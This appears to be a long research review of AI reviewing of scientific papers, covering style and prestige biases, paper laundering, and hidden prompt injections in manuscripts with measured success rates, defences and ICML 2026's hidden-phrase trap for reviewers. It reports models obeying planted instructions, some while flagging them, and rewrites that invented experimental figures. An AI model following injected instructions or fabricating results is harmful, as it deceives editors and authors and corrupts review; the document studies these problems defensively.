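| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 7.0 | 0.41 | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 6.0 | 0.51 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 3.7 | 0.31 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 55% | 19% | 2.9 | 0.78 | 19.6% | 7.9% |
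| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 2.7 | 0.14 | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 1.3 | 0.22 | 15.1% | 10.1% |

All six models gave the confident versions higher scores on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6's gap of 0.41 points is smaller than the variation between two runs on a single paper, but across 504 papers it is about 13 times its standard error. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose scores vary much more between runs, the gap is still nearly three times its standard error.

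Hedging lowered Claude's acceptance rate by about 18 percentage points. Gemma 3 and Qwen3 VL accepted almost everything in either style, so their decisions barely changed. But they gave hedged papers lower scores, so a conference that ranked papers by those scores would put cautious authors at a disadvantage.

Most of the effect seems to be a penalty for hedging. The hedged versions contained 13.6 hedges per thousand words, compared with 1.5 in the originals and 0.8 in the confident versions. All six models scored the hedged versions below the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions above the originals. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues added hedges to the confident versions, all three models they tested gave lower scores. Adding boosters (words like "clearly") to the hedged versions lowered scores further. For an author who already writes plainly, heavy hedging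 would therefore lower scores much more than sounding bolder would raise them.

### Whether the content stayed the same

Macharla Vasu and colleagues checked the content only with automated measures. Every version scored at least 0.99 out of 1 for similarity to the original in meaning and vocabulary. High scores were almost guaranteed because about 72% of the sentences in the hedged versions and 80% in the confident ones were identical to the originals. On a stricter measure of factual consistency, the confident versions scored 0.965 and the hedged ones 0.895. The hedged versions' score rose to 0.935 once the researchers removed the hedges and boosters from the comparison.

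One of their examples shows how hard it is to change confidence without changing a claim. The original passage states that a rewrite "should preserve the scientific content", but the confident version states that it "preserves the scientific content", which turns a requirement into a finding. Specialists would need to compare a sample of the papers to find out how often this happened.

A reviewer might also have good reason to trust hedged claims less, since authors usually know how solid their results are. In this experiment, though, a model wrote the hedges and was told not to change the evidence, so they carried no information about it. All six reviewing models still scored the confident versions higher on soundness, significance and evidence. Clearer prose can't fully explain this, because clarity scores from three of the six did not differ significantly between versions.

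### Native-like and non-native-like English

The six models in Macharla Vasu and colleagues' study did not significantly favour native-like over non-native-like English. Native-like versions won 0.9 to 1.3 times as often as non-native-like ones. Four models gave the native-like versions slightly better marks for clarity, but this did not carry over into the overall rating.

A null result like this could mean the rewrites were too similar for any reviewer to tell apart. To check, the researchers told the models to give substantial weight to linguistic style and repeated the test on 126 papers. GPT-5.5 then preferred the native-like version 6.8 times as often, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 4.3 times as often, and Gemini 3.5 Flash 2.2 times as often. These three models could evidently detect the difference and had mostly ignored it before. GLM-4.7 showed no preference even with the new instruction,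 so its earlier null result is less informative.

The non-native-like versions were all grammatical and fit to publish, and differed from the native-like ones in features such as range of vocabulary. The experiment therefore does not show how models treat papers with language errors.

Human reviewers may be less fair in this respect. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Politzer-Ahles and colleagues, which found preliminary evidence that people rate the same abstract lower when it is written in non-native-like English. They also cite a study of the journal *Stroke*, which found that submissions from non-English-speaking countries had lower acceptance rates even after adjustment for other factors. The first study covered only abstracts, and the second can't separate the effect of language from other differences between countries. No one has yet tested people and models on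 the same rewritten papers.

### Paper laundering

Authors can also have a model rewrite a paper to get a higher score from an AI reviewer. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* uses the term "paper laundering" for automatic rewrites that raise AI scores without any new science. Baumann and colleagues had an AI reviewer assess 60 ICLR papers, then gave each paper and its review to a second model with instructions to revise the text for a higher score. An AI reviewer then scored the revised papers. Nobody checked or corrected the rewrites, which cost about $0.25 each.

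They tried four sets of instructions, two rewriting models (GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4) and three reviewing models (the same two and Claude Sonnet 4.5), which makes 24 conditions. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale, and the gain was statistically significant in nearly every condition. With every reviewing model, more papers' scores rose than fell.

Part of the gain may be deserved. Authors pay editors to make their papers clearer, and a reviewer who understands a paper better can reasonably score it higher. Baumann and colleagues agree that AI can improve a manuscript, but argue that laundering adds no experiments and has no human oversight, so authors may be responsible for plagiarism or false statements they never noticed. They also argue that papers would become more alike even if each one became clearer. The average similarity between the papers' abstracts and introductions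 rose from 0.497 to 0.529 after laundering.

These replies concern the side effects of laundering more than whether the higher scores were wrong. Better evidence comes from Baumann and colleagues, who inspected by hand five papers that gained at least a point. Most of the changes were stylistic, but one paper had a new experiment with invented accuracy figures, and another had a new theorem without a proof. A reviewer should lower a paper's score for such additions. Five papers selected for their large gains can't show how common fabrication was. Baumann and colleagues also did not have independent experts compare the original and laundered versions, so it is unclear how much of the 0.45-point gain was deserved.

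Laundering is also a less controlled test of style than the confidence experiment, because the rewriting model had access to the reviewer's criticisms and could change the content. On average, the model added 52 hedging words to a paper and removed 29. Since hedging lowered scores in the confidence experiment, the gain from laundering probably came from something else, such as text that addressed the first review's criticisms.

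### Preference for AI text and for the same model family

The two GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than Claude did, which Baumann and colleagues consider consistent with earlier evidence that models favour their own writing. But GPT models did all the rewriting, so Claude may simply respond less to rewritten papers in general. To separate these explanations, a tester needs two model families, A and B, that each write papers and review both sets:

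same-family preference = (A's score for A's papers − A's score for B's papers) − (B's score for A's papers − B's score for B's papers)

If family A simply writes better papers, both reviewers will score them higher by the same amount and the result will be zero.

Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, came closer to this design. They had six models write 120 fake economics papers and four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, rate them. Nearly all of these raters gave their highest ratings to papers by Claude. Claude's papers may have been better, or the raters may have shared a preference for them, but a preference for their own model family can't explain the high ratings from other companies' models.

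A general preference for AI-written text would affect more authors. *LLM-REVal* compared 100 ICLR papers with 100 AI-written papers on the same topics. A reviewing system built on DeepSeek-R1 accepted 78% of the AI papers and 49% of the human ones, although the AI had predicted its results instead of running experiments. Reviewing systems built on three other model families showed the same preference. For the 15 pairs in which the AI paper had the largest lead, human annotators preferred the human paper in 56.7% of judgements and the AI paper in 33.3%. Annotators would probably disagree with the reviewing system less across all 100 pairs, because it was most likely to be wrong on these 15.

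At real conferences, differences between papers explain much of the apparent preference for AI-assisted text. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, studied more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews, using word frequencies to identify AI-assisted text. At ICLR, AI-assisted reviews scored human-written papers 0.25 points higher than other reviews did, and AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. This 0.38-point difference fell to about 0.10 when the study compared only reviews of the same paper, and the remainder could be chance (*p* = 0.058).

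They conclude that AI-assisted reviews are lenient towards weak papers of every kind, and that AI-assisted papers are more often weak. This combination can look like favouritism. Other reviewers gave human-written papers an average of 5.12 and AI-assisted papers 4.15. In an extreme case, a reviewer who gave every paper a 6 would exceed those averages by 0.88 points for human-written papers and 1.85 for AI-assisted ones, and so would appear to favour AI-assisted papers by 0.97 points.

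A small preference could still exist. When Sharma and colleagues grouped papers by quality, only 333 were AI-assisted, and one of their two methods still found a preference among papers of middling quality. People also made the final decision on these scores. *LLM-REVal* tested a model working alone, and avoided differences in quality by having a model polish the wording of human papers. With 40% of the text polished, the average score of one group rose from 5.69 to 5.94. The evidence suggests that models give higher scores to AI-style prose, but by much less than a simple comparison of AI-written and human papers implies.

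### Names, affiliations and reputations

Machine-learning conferences usually hide authors' names from reviewers, but many journals do not. In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) tested how nine models, all now old, respond to author information. They attached invented author profiles to 252 ICLR 2025 papers and changed one detail at a time.

All nine models favoured authors from highly ranked universities, though most ratings did not change. For accepted papers, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite rated the paper higher with the highly ranked university in 25.2% of comparisons and with the lower-ranked one in 7.4%. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 1.7% and 1.1%. Most models also rated papers higher when the author was a senior researcher rather than an undergraduate. Every model favoured an author with 100 papers at top venues over one with none in at least a fifth of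 comparisons, and the reverse was rare. Gender had smaller effects that differed in direction between models.

Whole-number ratings can hide a bias, because a change of university may shift the probabilities a model assigns to each possible rating without changing which rating is most likely. *Justice in Judgment* therefore also compared the probability-weighted average ratings. By this measure, Ministral 8B favoured the highly ranked university in 68.6% of comparisons and the other in 26.6%, although its actual rating changed in only about 6%. This measure shows the direction of a bias well but is a poor measure of its size, because a difference of 0.01 points counts as favouring one university.

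Fame may matter more than affiliation. When Pataranutaporn and colleagues put the names of top male economists on papers, GPT-4o mini rated them 0.39 points higher than the same papers without names. This gap was larger than the one between its ratings of papers from the top 25 journals and papers from journals ranked 51 to 75. Randomly generated names had no clear effect. Three of the four models favoured famous authors, and all four favoured authors from MIT and Harvard.

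Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a much smaller effect of prestige in *Prestige over merit*. They had GPT-4o-mini assess ten *PNAS* papers under 40 invented author names and four universities, collecting 402,500 responses. Compared with Harvard or Stanford, a less prestigious university lowered quality scores by 1.0% when the model acted as editor and by 0.6% when it acted as reviewer. Recommendations to reject rose from 6.7% to 7.2%. These were good papers that the journal had already published, so few were close to rejection, and Howell and colleagues expect that the effect could be larger for borderline submissions.

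Human reviewers can respond to prestige far more strongly. Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe an experiment by Huber and colleagues (2022), who invited 3,300 people to review a finance paper by a Nobel laureate and a little-known co-author. Of the reviewers who saw only the little-known name, 65.4% recommended rejection, compared with 48.2% of those who saw no name and 22.6% of those who saw the laureate's name.

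These results don't show that models are less biased than people. Huber and colleagues used one paper and an exceptionally famous author, while Howell and colleagues paired invented authors with papers that were unlikely to be rejected under any name. Howell and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model's bias is larger or smaller than people's, because they had no human reviews of the same manuscripts.

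The simplest remedy is to hide authors' identities, which should work better for a model than for people because a conference controls everything the model sees. But removing names may not be enough. GPT-4o-mini, without internet access, identified who wrote six of the ten papers in Howell and colleagues' study, apparently because its training data included earlier versions or press coverage. The researchers altered titles and abstracts until it no longer could. A conference should therefore ask the model who wrote each anonymous submission, and treat its score with caution if it answers correctly. Telling the model to be fair is less reliable than hiding identities, according to earlier research that Howell and colleagues cite.

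### Why repeatability helps both testers and authors

A bias is easier to detect in a reviewer whose scores vary less between runs. Suppose two models both penalise hedging by 0.2 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores vary by 0.49 points between runs, and Gemini 3.5 Flash's by 1.24. By the style test's formula, a tester would need about 48 papers for the gap to reach twice its standard error with variation like Claude's, but about 308 with variation like Gemini's. Human scores vary about as much as Gemini's, and the tester would also have to find a different person for each version of a paper.

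An author can use the same formula on a single paper by running each version many times. Detecting a gain of 0.2 points would take about 48 runs per version with the steadier model and 308 with the other. Detecting Claude's actual gap of 0.41 points would take about a dozen runs per version. The author can then keep the changes that raise the score and try others.

A noisier model would penalise hedging just as much on average, so noise makes the bias harder to discover but doesn't make the reviewer fairer. Once someone publishes evidence of the bias, authors can exploit it without running any tests. Macharla Vasu and colleagues acknowledge that their findings could be used in this way. Keeping such results secret would mainly help authors who run their own experiments.

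In the laundering experiment, the same kind of rewrite raised scores from all three reviewing models, so a tactic that works on one AI reviewer may also work on others.

Making these biases easier to check for can also make them easier to exploit. Baumann and colleagues want conferences to publish the model version and prompts they use so that outsiders can audit the system, but authors could use the same information to run a close copy of the reviewer. Baumann and colleagues therefore also want conferences to test their systems against laundering before deployment and to keep easily gamed systems from influencing decisions.

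## Hidden instructions in submitted papers

An author can hide an instruction in a paper's file for an AI reviewer to praise the paper. Unlike laundering, this leaves the visible text unchanged. It is a form of prompt injection, in which text in a document acts as an instruction to a model that reads it.

An AI reviewer receives the conference's instructions and the submitted paper as one stream of text, with no dependable barrier between them. If a manuscript contains a demand for a high score, a human reviewer would know that the author had written it, but a model may follow it as if it came from the editor. The problem is older than AI peer review. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, describes how the researcher Arvind Narayanan used hidden text on a web page in March 2023 to make Microsoft's Bing chatbot give false information. Job applicants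 later tried the same trick on software that screens CVs.

Hidden instructions can only affect a review if the reviewer uses AI, but many reviewers do, with or without permission. In Baumann and colleagues' ICLR 2026 data, at least 41% of papers had a review labelled as fully AI-generated.

### The discoveries of 2025 and the response

In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported that it had found hidden instructions in 17 preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. The authors came from 14 universities in eight countries and worked mostly in computer science, according to The Japan Times. Lin also searched that month and found 18 such papers, all on the preprint server arXiv. The 18 papers contained only six different hidden texts, which suggests that authors were copying from each other. Lin found none on four other preprint servers or in published papers. The true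 number is probably higher, because authors could include the text in the version they send to reviewers and remove it before posting the paper publicly.

One author planned to withdraw the paper. Another defended the practice as a way to catch lazy reviewers who break the rules by using AI. Lin rejects this defence because a genuine trap would use an instruction that doesn't benefit the author, whereas all of these were requests for favourable treatment. They would also have made poor traps, since a favourable review doesn't show that a model wrote it.

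Stevens Institute of Technology and Dalhousie University ordered papers removed and began investigations, according to *Universities Withdraw Preprints and Probe Hidden AI Prompt Manipulation*, a summary by the news site Particle.news. ICLR 2026 classified hidden instructions to models as research misconduct. AISTATS 2026 did the same for hidden instructions that ask for a favourable review, as Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, a survey of 230 publications and policies. Lin prefers the milder term "questionable research practice", because some authors may have copied the text naively.

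By November 2026 the problem had reached journals. Taylor & Francis retracted an article that contained such instructions because it had breached the publisher's editorial policies, according to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026). Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) also describes a hidden instruction that Nick Brown, who investigates research misconduct, found in a preprint on SSRN, one of the servers where Lin had found none. The journal version no longer contained the text, so a search of published articles would have missed it.

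### How much hidden instructions change reviews

Results differ widely, even for the same model. Bonifazi and colleagues had three models review their 400 ICLR and NeurIPS papers with and without a hidden request for acceptance. The request raised GPT-4o mini's average score by about 0.3 points out of 10 and Gemini 1.5 Flash's by 0.40 to 0.45. It had no significant effect on Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores, although the average for NeurIPS papers fell by 0.1. In one review, GPT-4o mini penalised the paper for the hidden text and gave it a 1. An author who hid such a request would have risked exposure for a gain no larger than the average gain from paper laundering.

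The reviewer's own instructions had a much larger effect. When Bonifazi and colleagues told GPT-4o mini to recommend rejection, its average score for ICLR papers fell by 1.5 points, and the hidden request recovered only 0.5 points of that drop.

Choi, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models*, found far stronger effects. They tested one urology paper and three versions of it with planted flaws, running each test 30 times. With hidden text, three older models went from never recommending acceptance to recommending it almost every time. Even when told to be strict, two of them still accepted every manuscript, and the third recommended minor revision for all of them and raised its scores. Hidden text also reduced the share of reviews that identified every planted flaw from 18.9% to 8.5%.

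Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had resisted in Bonifazi and colleagues' study, was one of the models that failed. Its average score rose from 2.5 to 5 out of 5, and the standard deviation fell from 0.5 to zero. The manipulated reviewer would have appeared perfectly consistent in a repeat-run test. The two studies used different hidden texts, papers and reviewing instructions, so we can't tell which difference mattered. Choi and colleagues' result also depends on a single paper. But a model that resists one hidden text may still follow another.

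*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared models more fairly by testing twelve of them with the same hidden instruction on 898 papers. The table shows results for seven of the models and includes only papers that each model had scored below 8 out of 10 without the hidden text.

| Model | Released | Score rose, NeurIPS 2022 | Score rose, ICLR 2025 | Reached 8 or more, ICLR 2025 |
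|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 96.4% | 25.8% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | August 2025 | 20.2% | 14.3% | 7.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 13.0% | 7.3% | 0.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 10.0% | 8.8% | 3.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 77.1% | 74.5% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | May 2026 | 78.6% | 75.6% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | March 2026 | 78.4% | 35.7% | 25.0% |

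OpenAI's newer models resisted hidden instructions much better than its older ones, but Google's showed no such improvement. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the newest model in the test and one of the easiest to manipulate, so an editor can't assume that a recent model is safe. The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than any of these and would need to be tested separately.

The percentages exaggerate the practical difference between the Gemini and GPT models. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is so lenient that it scored only 14% of the ICLR 2025 papers (about 41) below 8 even without the hidden text. The hidden text lifted about 9% of all ICLR 2025 papers to an 8 or higher with this model, compared with 0.4% with GPT-5.4. Some of the small rises for GPT-5.4 and Claude may be ordinary variation between runs.

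A small average change in score can also hide large changes in both directions. *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) added hidden text to 50 rejected papers and tested four reviewing systems on them. The text strongly influenced all four. One system, built on Claude Sonnet 4, raised its average score by only 0.26 points, but the changes for individual papers had a standard deviation of 1.85. This system detected the manipulation in eight papers and treated most of these cases as serious ethical violations.

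Wang and colleagues found only limited evidence that manipulation has changed official decisions at conferences or journals. Nearly all the measurements come from experiments in which a model worked alone, but an area chair would normally also see human reviews.

### Why uniform reviewers are easier to attack

An author who wins over one human referee gains nothing with the others. Suppose a hidden instruction has a 20% chance of swaying any one reviewer. It will sway all three of a paper's reviewers only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) if they respond independently, but 20% of the time if they are copies of one model that always responds in the same way.

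The same text would work at every journal that uses that model in a similar way, and for every author who copies it. The 18 papers shared six texts, which shows that authors do copy. An author with access to the model can also test a text in advance, as with changes of style, and then either submit one that is nearly certain to work or decide not to try, instead of taking a 20% chance.

Using several models offers some protection, because models differ so much in how well they resist hidden instructions. If GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reviewed the same manipulated paper, their scores would often diverge, and an area chair might investigate. Ten runs of Gemini alone would not produce that gap. The protection is incomplete, though. Wang and colleagues describe experiments in which hidden instructions developed against one model also worked on others.

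### Defences

The simplest defence is to screen the file before a model reads it. Software can compare the text extracted from the file with the text visible on the page, and flag or remove anything that isn't visible. *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (2026) proposes starting with this kind of cleaning, then running AI checks and leaving the decision to people. Screening can block common forms of hidden text, but it can't stop manipulation through visible prose, such as paper laundering.

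Another approach is to make the model treat the paper only as material to assess, never as a source of instructions. The easiest way to attempt this is to put a warning in the prompt. Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection*, tested a warning on four models, all now old, using 180 medical manuscripts. They first recorded each model's verdict, then hid an instruction in the manuscript to give the opposite one. The verdict changed in 84.4% of cases without a warning, and in 76.8% when the prompt told the model to disregard and report any such text. DeepSeek-V3 reported the hidden text in 61.1% of manuscripts but changed its verdict in 99.4%, so a model can detect an instruction and still follow it.

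Tomazini and colleagues conclude that warnings don't meaningfully help, but their figures are more encouraging for hidden text that pushes towards acceptance, which is the kind authors attempt. The models had initially accepted most manuscripts, so 643 of the 720 tests pushed them towards rejection. In the other 77, the warning reduced the number of changed verdicts from 58 to 31. That is still far too many for a journal to rely on warnings. The study did not run the unaltered manuscripts twice, so it can't rule out that some of these verdicts would have changed without any hidden text.

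Stronger versions of this defence change the system around the model or the model itself. Teo and colleagues think their system detected some manipulation partly because it received both the text and images of the pages, where the hidden words did not appear. In another of their systems, a second model that never saw the hidden text combined the reviews, which may have weakened the hidden text's effect. Wang and colleagues describe a detection prompt that caught many hidden instructions and brought scores back towards normal. It worked less well once attackers adapted to it, so testing a defence only against known attacks is not realistic. They also describe SafeReview, which trains a reviewing model against progressively stronger attacks. This preserved the ranking of papers better than training on a fixed set of attacks.

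People still need to check what the software flags. Suppose that 24 of 24,000 submissions contain hidden instructions, and the software catches all of them but also flags 1% of the other papers. That would produce about 240 false alarms. Some would be predictable, such as a paper about prompt injection that quotes examples. Human reviewers can also protect a journal by reading the paper and judging it independently, but not if they paste in a model's review unread.

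### How ICML 2026 caught reviewers

ICML 2026 used hidden instructions to catch reviewers who had broken a promise not to use AI. One of the conference's two policies banned language models, and the other allowed them for understanding papers and polishing reviews. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues stress in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) that every reviewer under the ban had either chosen it or said they would accept either policy.

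The organisers built on a method from *Detecting LLM-generated peer reviews*. They added an instruction, invisible to human readers, to each submitted PDF, telling a model to include two phrases in its review. Software drew the phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000. Unlike the instructions in the 2025 preprints, these did not favour anyone's paper, and the organisers could search the reviews for the phrases.

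The random draw protects honest reviewers from being flagged by chance. If a human-written review happens to contain 50 phrases from the list, the chance that both of the paper's phrases are among them is about (50 / 170,000)², or one in 12 million. Across the conference's roughly 80,000 reviews, the chance of one such coincidence or more would be below 1%. Software that guesses from writing style whether AI wrote a text can't offer a comparable guarantee. A person also checked every flagged review, partly to make sure that the reviewer wasn't just reporting the hidden instruction.

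The organisers found 795 violations, about 1% of all reviews, by 506 reviewers. They deleted these reviews and removed 51 reviewers from the pool because more than half of their reviews were violations. They also rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, without further review because each paper's "reciprocal reviewer", the person designated to review for the conference in connection with that submission, had broken the rule. Because of the penalties, some area chairs had to find replacement reviewers.

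The 795 flagged reviews are surely an undercount. The method was public knowledge for almost the entire review period, and a reviewer could avoid detection by removing the mark or rewriting the model's text. Agarwal and colleagues say the method may catch only the most careless violations. It also doesn't measure the quality of the flagged reviews.

Some researchers object that traps treat reviewers as suspects and damage the trust that peer review depends on. Agarwal and colleagues argue that enforcing an agreed rule protects that trust. Their argument is fairly strong for ICML because nobody who strongly preferred to use AI had to work under the ban.

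The trap depends on models following hidden instructions, the same weakness that dishonest authors exploit. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most of the leading models included the phrases more than 80% of the time. GPT-5.4, released a few weeks later, rarely raised its score in response to hidden instructions to praise the paper. Models may be learning to refuse requests that look dishonest while still following harmless ones. If developers make models ignore every instruction in a manuscript, AI reviewers will be harder to manipulate, but conferences will lose this way of catching reviewers who secretly use AI.

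## Choosing what role an AI reviewer plays

The damage a biased or manipulated AI reviewer can do depends on its role. An author who fools a reference checker gains very little, but one who fools a reviewer with a vote may get a paper accepted. The table lists six possible roles, from least to most influential.

| Role | What matters more | How failure would show |
|---|---|---|
| Checking for errors | Consistency for fixed rules, expert judgement for scientific flaws | The tool flags sound papers and misses planted errors |
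| Advising authors | Expert judgement | Authors find the advice wrong or trivial |
| Advising reviewers | Consistency, because every review should meet the same guidelines | Reviews become longer but no more accurate |
| Adding one labelled review | Expert judgement | Reviewers change their scores because of mistaken criticisms |
| Replacing a reviewer | Expert judgement, and errors unlike those of the other reviewers | Important criticisms disappear from every panel |
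| Deciding | Expert judgement first, then consistency between similar papers | The system keeps rejecting good papers of one kind |

Failures are harder to notice in the later roles. Authors can ignore bad advice because they know their paper well. But a conference that replaced a reviewer with an AI wouldn't know which criticisms it was missing unless it sent the same papers to a second panel.

### Checking papers and advising authors

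*Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (Jessica, 2026) separates integrity checks, such as looking for fake citations or missing code, from "epistemic filters", which judge the science by signs such as statistical significance. Integrity checks are safer because an editor can confirm a fake citation quickly, and authors can hardly object to a rule that applies to everyone. Filters are riskier because authors will work towards whatever the software rewards and neglect other things, such as better theory or exploratory work. Jessica expects this even if the software only informs human reviewers.

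Scientific errors are harder to check for, but human reviewers often miss them. *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review* (Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues) describes a 1998 experiment in which reviewers found an average of two out of eight planted weaknesses, and 16% found none. The best of Hamroun's models caught 60.5% of planted flaws, so AI may already do better, although the two studies used different papers and flaws.

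The evidence for using AI to give authors feedback is fairly good. In 2026, the STOC and ICML conferences offered authors feedback from a Google AI tool. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) reports that 92.1% of participants found it helpful, and that 35.4% of authors with theory papers found gaps that took more than an hour to fix. The second figure is more convincing, because an author who spends that long fixing a gap has presumably found a real problem, whereas people can find feedback helpful without learning anything from it.

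Wang and colleagues report a randomised experiment with 31,020 preprints in which AI feedback raised the share that authors revised within a month by 12.55% relative to the control group. This shows that authors act on the advice, but not that their papers improve.

EMNLP, a conference on language processing, planned a 2026 trial in which authors could choose to receive AI reviews. In its *Call for Main Conference Papers*, EMNLP promised that these reviews would not inform any part of the decision process. The University of Texas at Austin's *Study Details* (2026) describes an anonymous survey on how useful and accurate the reviews were. EMNLP does not appear to have published results by early December 2026. Because the trial kept AI reviews out of decisions, even good results would mainly support using AI to advise authors.

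### Advising reviewers

ICLR 2025 tested a tool that commented on reviews instead of papers. According to Dudík and colleagues, Thakkar and colleagues studied more than 20,000 reviews and randomly chose which reviewers received AI feedback. Of those who did, 27% revised their reviews. The revised reviews were longer, and raters who did not know which version they were reading found them more informative.

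The improvement applies to reviewers who chose to revise. If the other 73% changed nothing, the average gain across all reviews was about a quarter as large. Length may also have influenced the raters. In an experiment at NeurIPS 2022, evaluators gave higher ratings to reviews that researchers had lengthened without adding useful information.

ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviewing for several language-processing conferences, is trying a more limited tool called REVAS. Reviewers can paste in the weaknesses section of their draft review, and the tool points out comments that are vague or hard to verify. It has no access to the paper and doesn't suggest criticisms or scores. In March 2026 it flagged 209 comments in 120 reviews, according to ACL Rolling Review's *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* (2026). The reviews improved after editing, but only by the tool's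 own measure. The organisers plan a better test by checking whether authors complain less about their reviews.

This kind of tool preserves more of the reviewers' independence than an AI review does, because the criticisms still come from them. But it can't supply knowledge that a reviewer lacks, and it might make a mistaken criticism more specific and therefore more persuasive.

### Adding one labelled review

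AAAI-26 gave each of the 22,977 papers in full review a review labelled as AI-generated. Biswas and colleagues report that the AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations and replaced no human reviewer. Each paper also had at least two human reviews in the first phase. The AI reviews cost less than $1 per paper, and the system produced them all in under a day.

The organisers then surveyed authors, reviewers and chairs, and received 5,834 responses. Respondents rated individual reviews on a five-point scale. The table shows the average difference between AI and human reviews on eight of the nine criteria, with negative numbers where the AI reviews did worse. The AI reviews also did better on the ninth criterion.

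| Criterion | Difference (points) |
|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raising points not considered before | +0.61 |
| Suggesting improvements to presentation | +0.54 |
| Suggesting improvements to research design | +0.49 |
| Thoroughness | +0.48 |
| Avoiding wrong or unhelpful suggestions | −0.11 |
| Avoiding technical errors of its own | −0.22 |
| Not overemphasising minor issues | −0.38 |

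The sizes of these gaps are uncertain because different people rated the two kinds of review. Authors gave 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. If authors are harsher judges than committee members, the averages for human reviews will look too low. The respondents were also volunteers, and only 12 of the responses about AI reviews came from area chairs, whose opinion matters most for decisions.

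Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found problems a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their view of the paper. That could mean the AI reviews did little harm or little good, and we can't tell which from the survey. Every paper received an AI review, so there was no comparison group to show what the committees would have decided without one.

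### The randomised experiment at ICML 2026

ICML 2026 did have a comparison group, but it was used to compare the conference's two policies on reviewers' use of AI (the ban and the more permissive one), not to test official AI reviews. Even the permissive policy did not let reviewers ask a model to judge papers. According to ICML's *Intro LLM Policy*, the organisers' top priority was to keep reviewers from delegating evaluation and review writing to models.

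Of the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either policy, the organisers randomly chose 1,686 and moved them to the ban. ICML accepted 27.0% of the papers moved to the ban and 26.5% of the rest, and their average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer, and area chairs rated them 0.08 points higher on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. Adjusting for length halved the difference in ratings.

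The organisers also randomly assigned 1,920 willing reviewers to the two policies, then compared their reviews of the same 940 papers. Scores differed by 0.002 points, plus or minus about 0.07.

The experiment could have missed an effect of AI on scores, because many reviewers broke the rules and the two groups' behaviour overlapped. Detection software labelled 48.2% of reviews under the ban as human-written, compared with 35.4% under the permissive policy, so the policy changed the label of only about one review in eight. If having a model write a review raised its score by half a point, the groups' average scores would differ by about 0.06 points (0.128 × 0.5), too little for the experiment to detect.

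The result is more informative about lighter use. In a survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban and 91.5% of those under the permissive policy said they had used a model. If any use of a model shifted scores by half a point, the two groups' averages would have differed by about 0.35 points, which would have been obvious. Polishing text and getting help with a difficult paper therefore seem to have little effect on average scores.

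The experiment also gives a reason to distrust surveys of users. Among reviewers who used a model, 57.2% said it had made them more confident in their evaluations, and 76.2% said it had improved their reviews. Yet when reviewers of the same paper were under different policies, their stated confidence was almost identical and area chairs rated their reviews equally. The overlap between the groups may hide some benefit, but people may also overestimate how much the model helps them.

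### Undeclared AI reviews

Conference review panels may already include AI-generated reviews before AI is given an official role. At ICLR 2026, detection software labelled 21% of reviews as fully AI-generated. ICLR required reviewers to disclose any use of a language model, but the labels don't show how many of these reviewers did. If the labelled reviews were spread at random over papers with four reviews each, 39% of papers would have none, 41% one and 20% two or more. Adding an official AI review to every paper would then leave about three in five with at least two AI reviews.

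This matters because a second AI review is likely to repeat errors and criticisms from the first, as the panel calculation showed. The chair would also know that the official review came from an AI, but not that the other one did. If both reviews call an experiment inadequate, the chair may take the second as confirmation of the first, even though similar models wrote them.

The 21% is an estimate. *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (Yu, 2026) found that it is difficult to tell whether an individual review is AI-generated. Detectors also often label human-written reviews as AI-generated when a model has only polished the wording. A conference can use detectors to estimate how common AI-generated reviews are, but shouldn't punish a reviewer on that evidence alone.

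Evidence from journals is much weaker. The economist Joshua Gans, in *what to do about ai referee reports*, guesses that models largely or entirely wrote about half of the reviews he had received that year. One sign he looks for is a complaint that proofs are missing when they are in the appendix. Human reviewers overlook appendices too, so his estimate could easily be too high.

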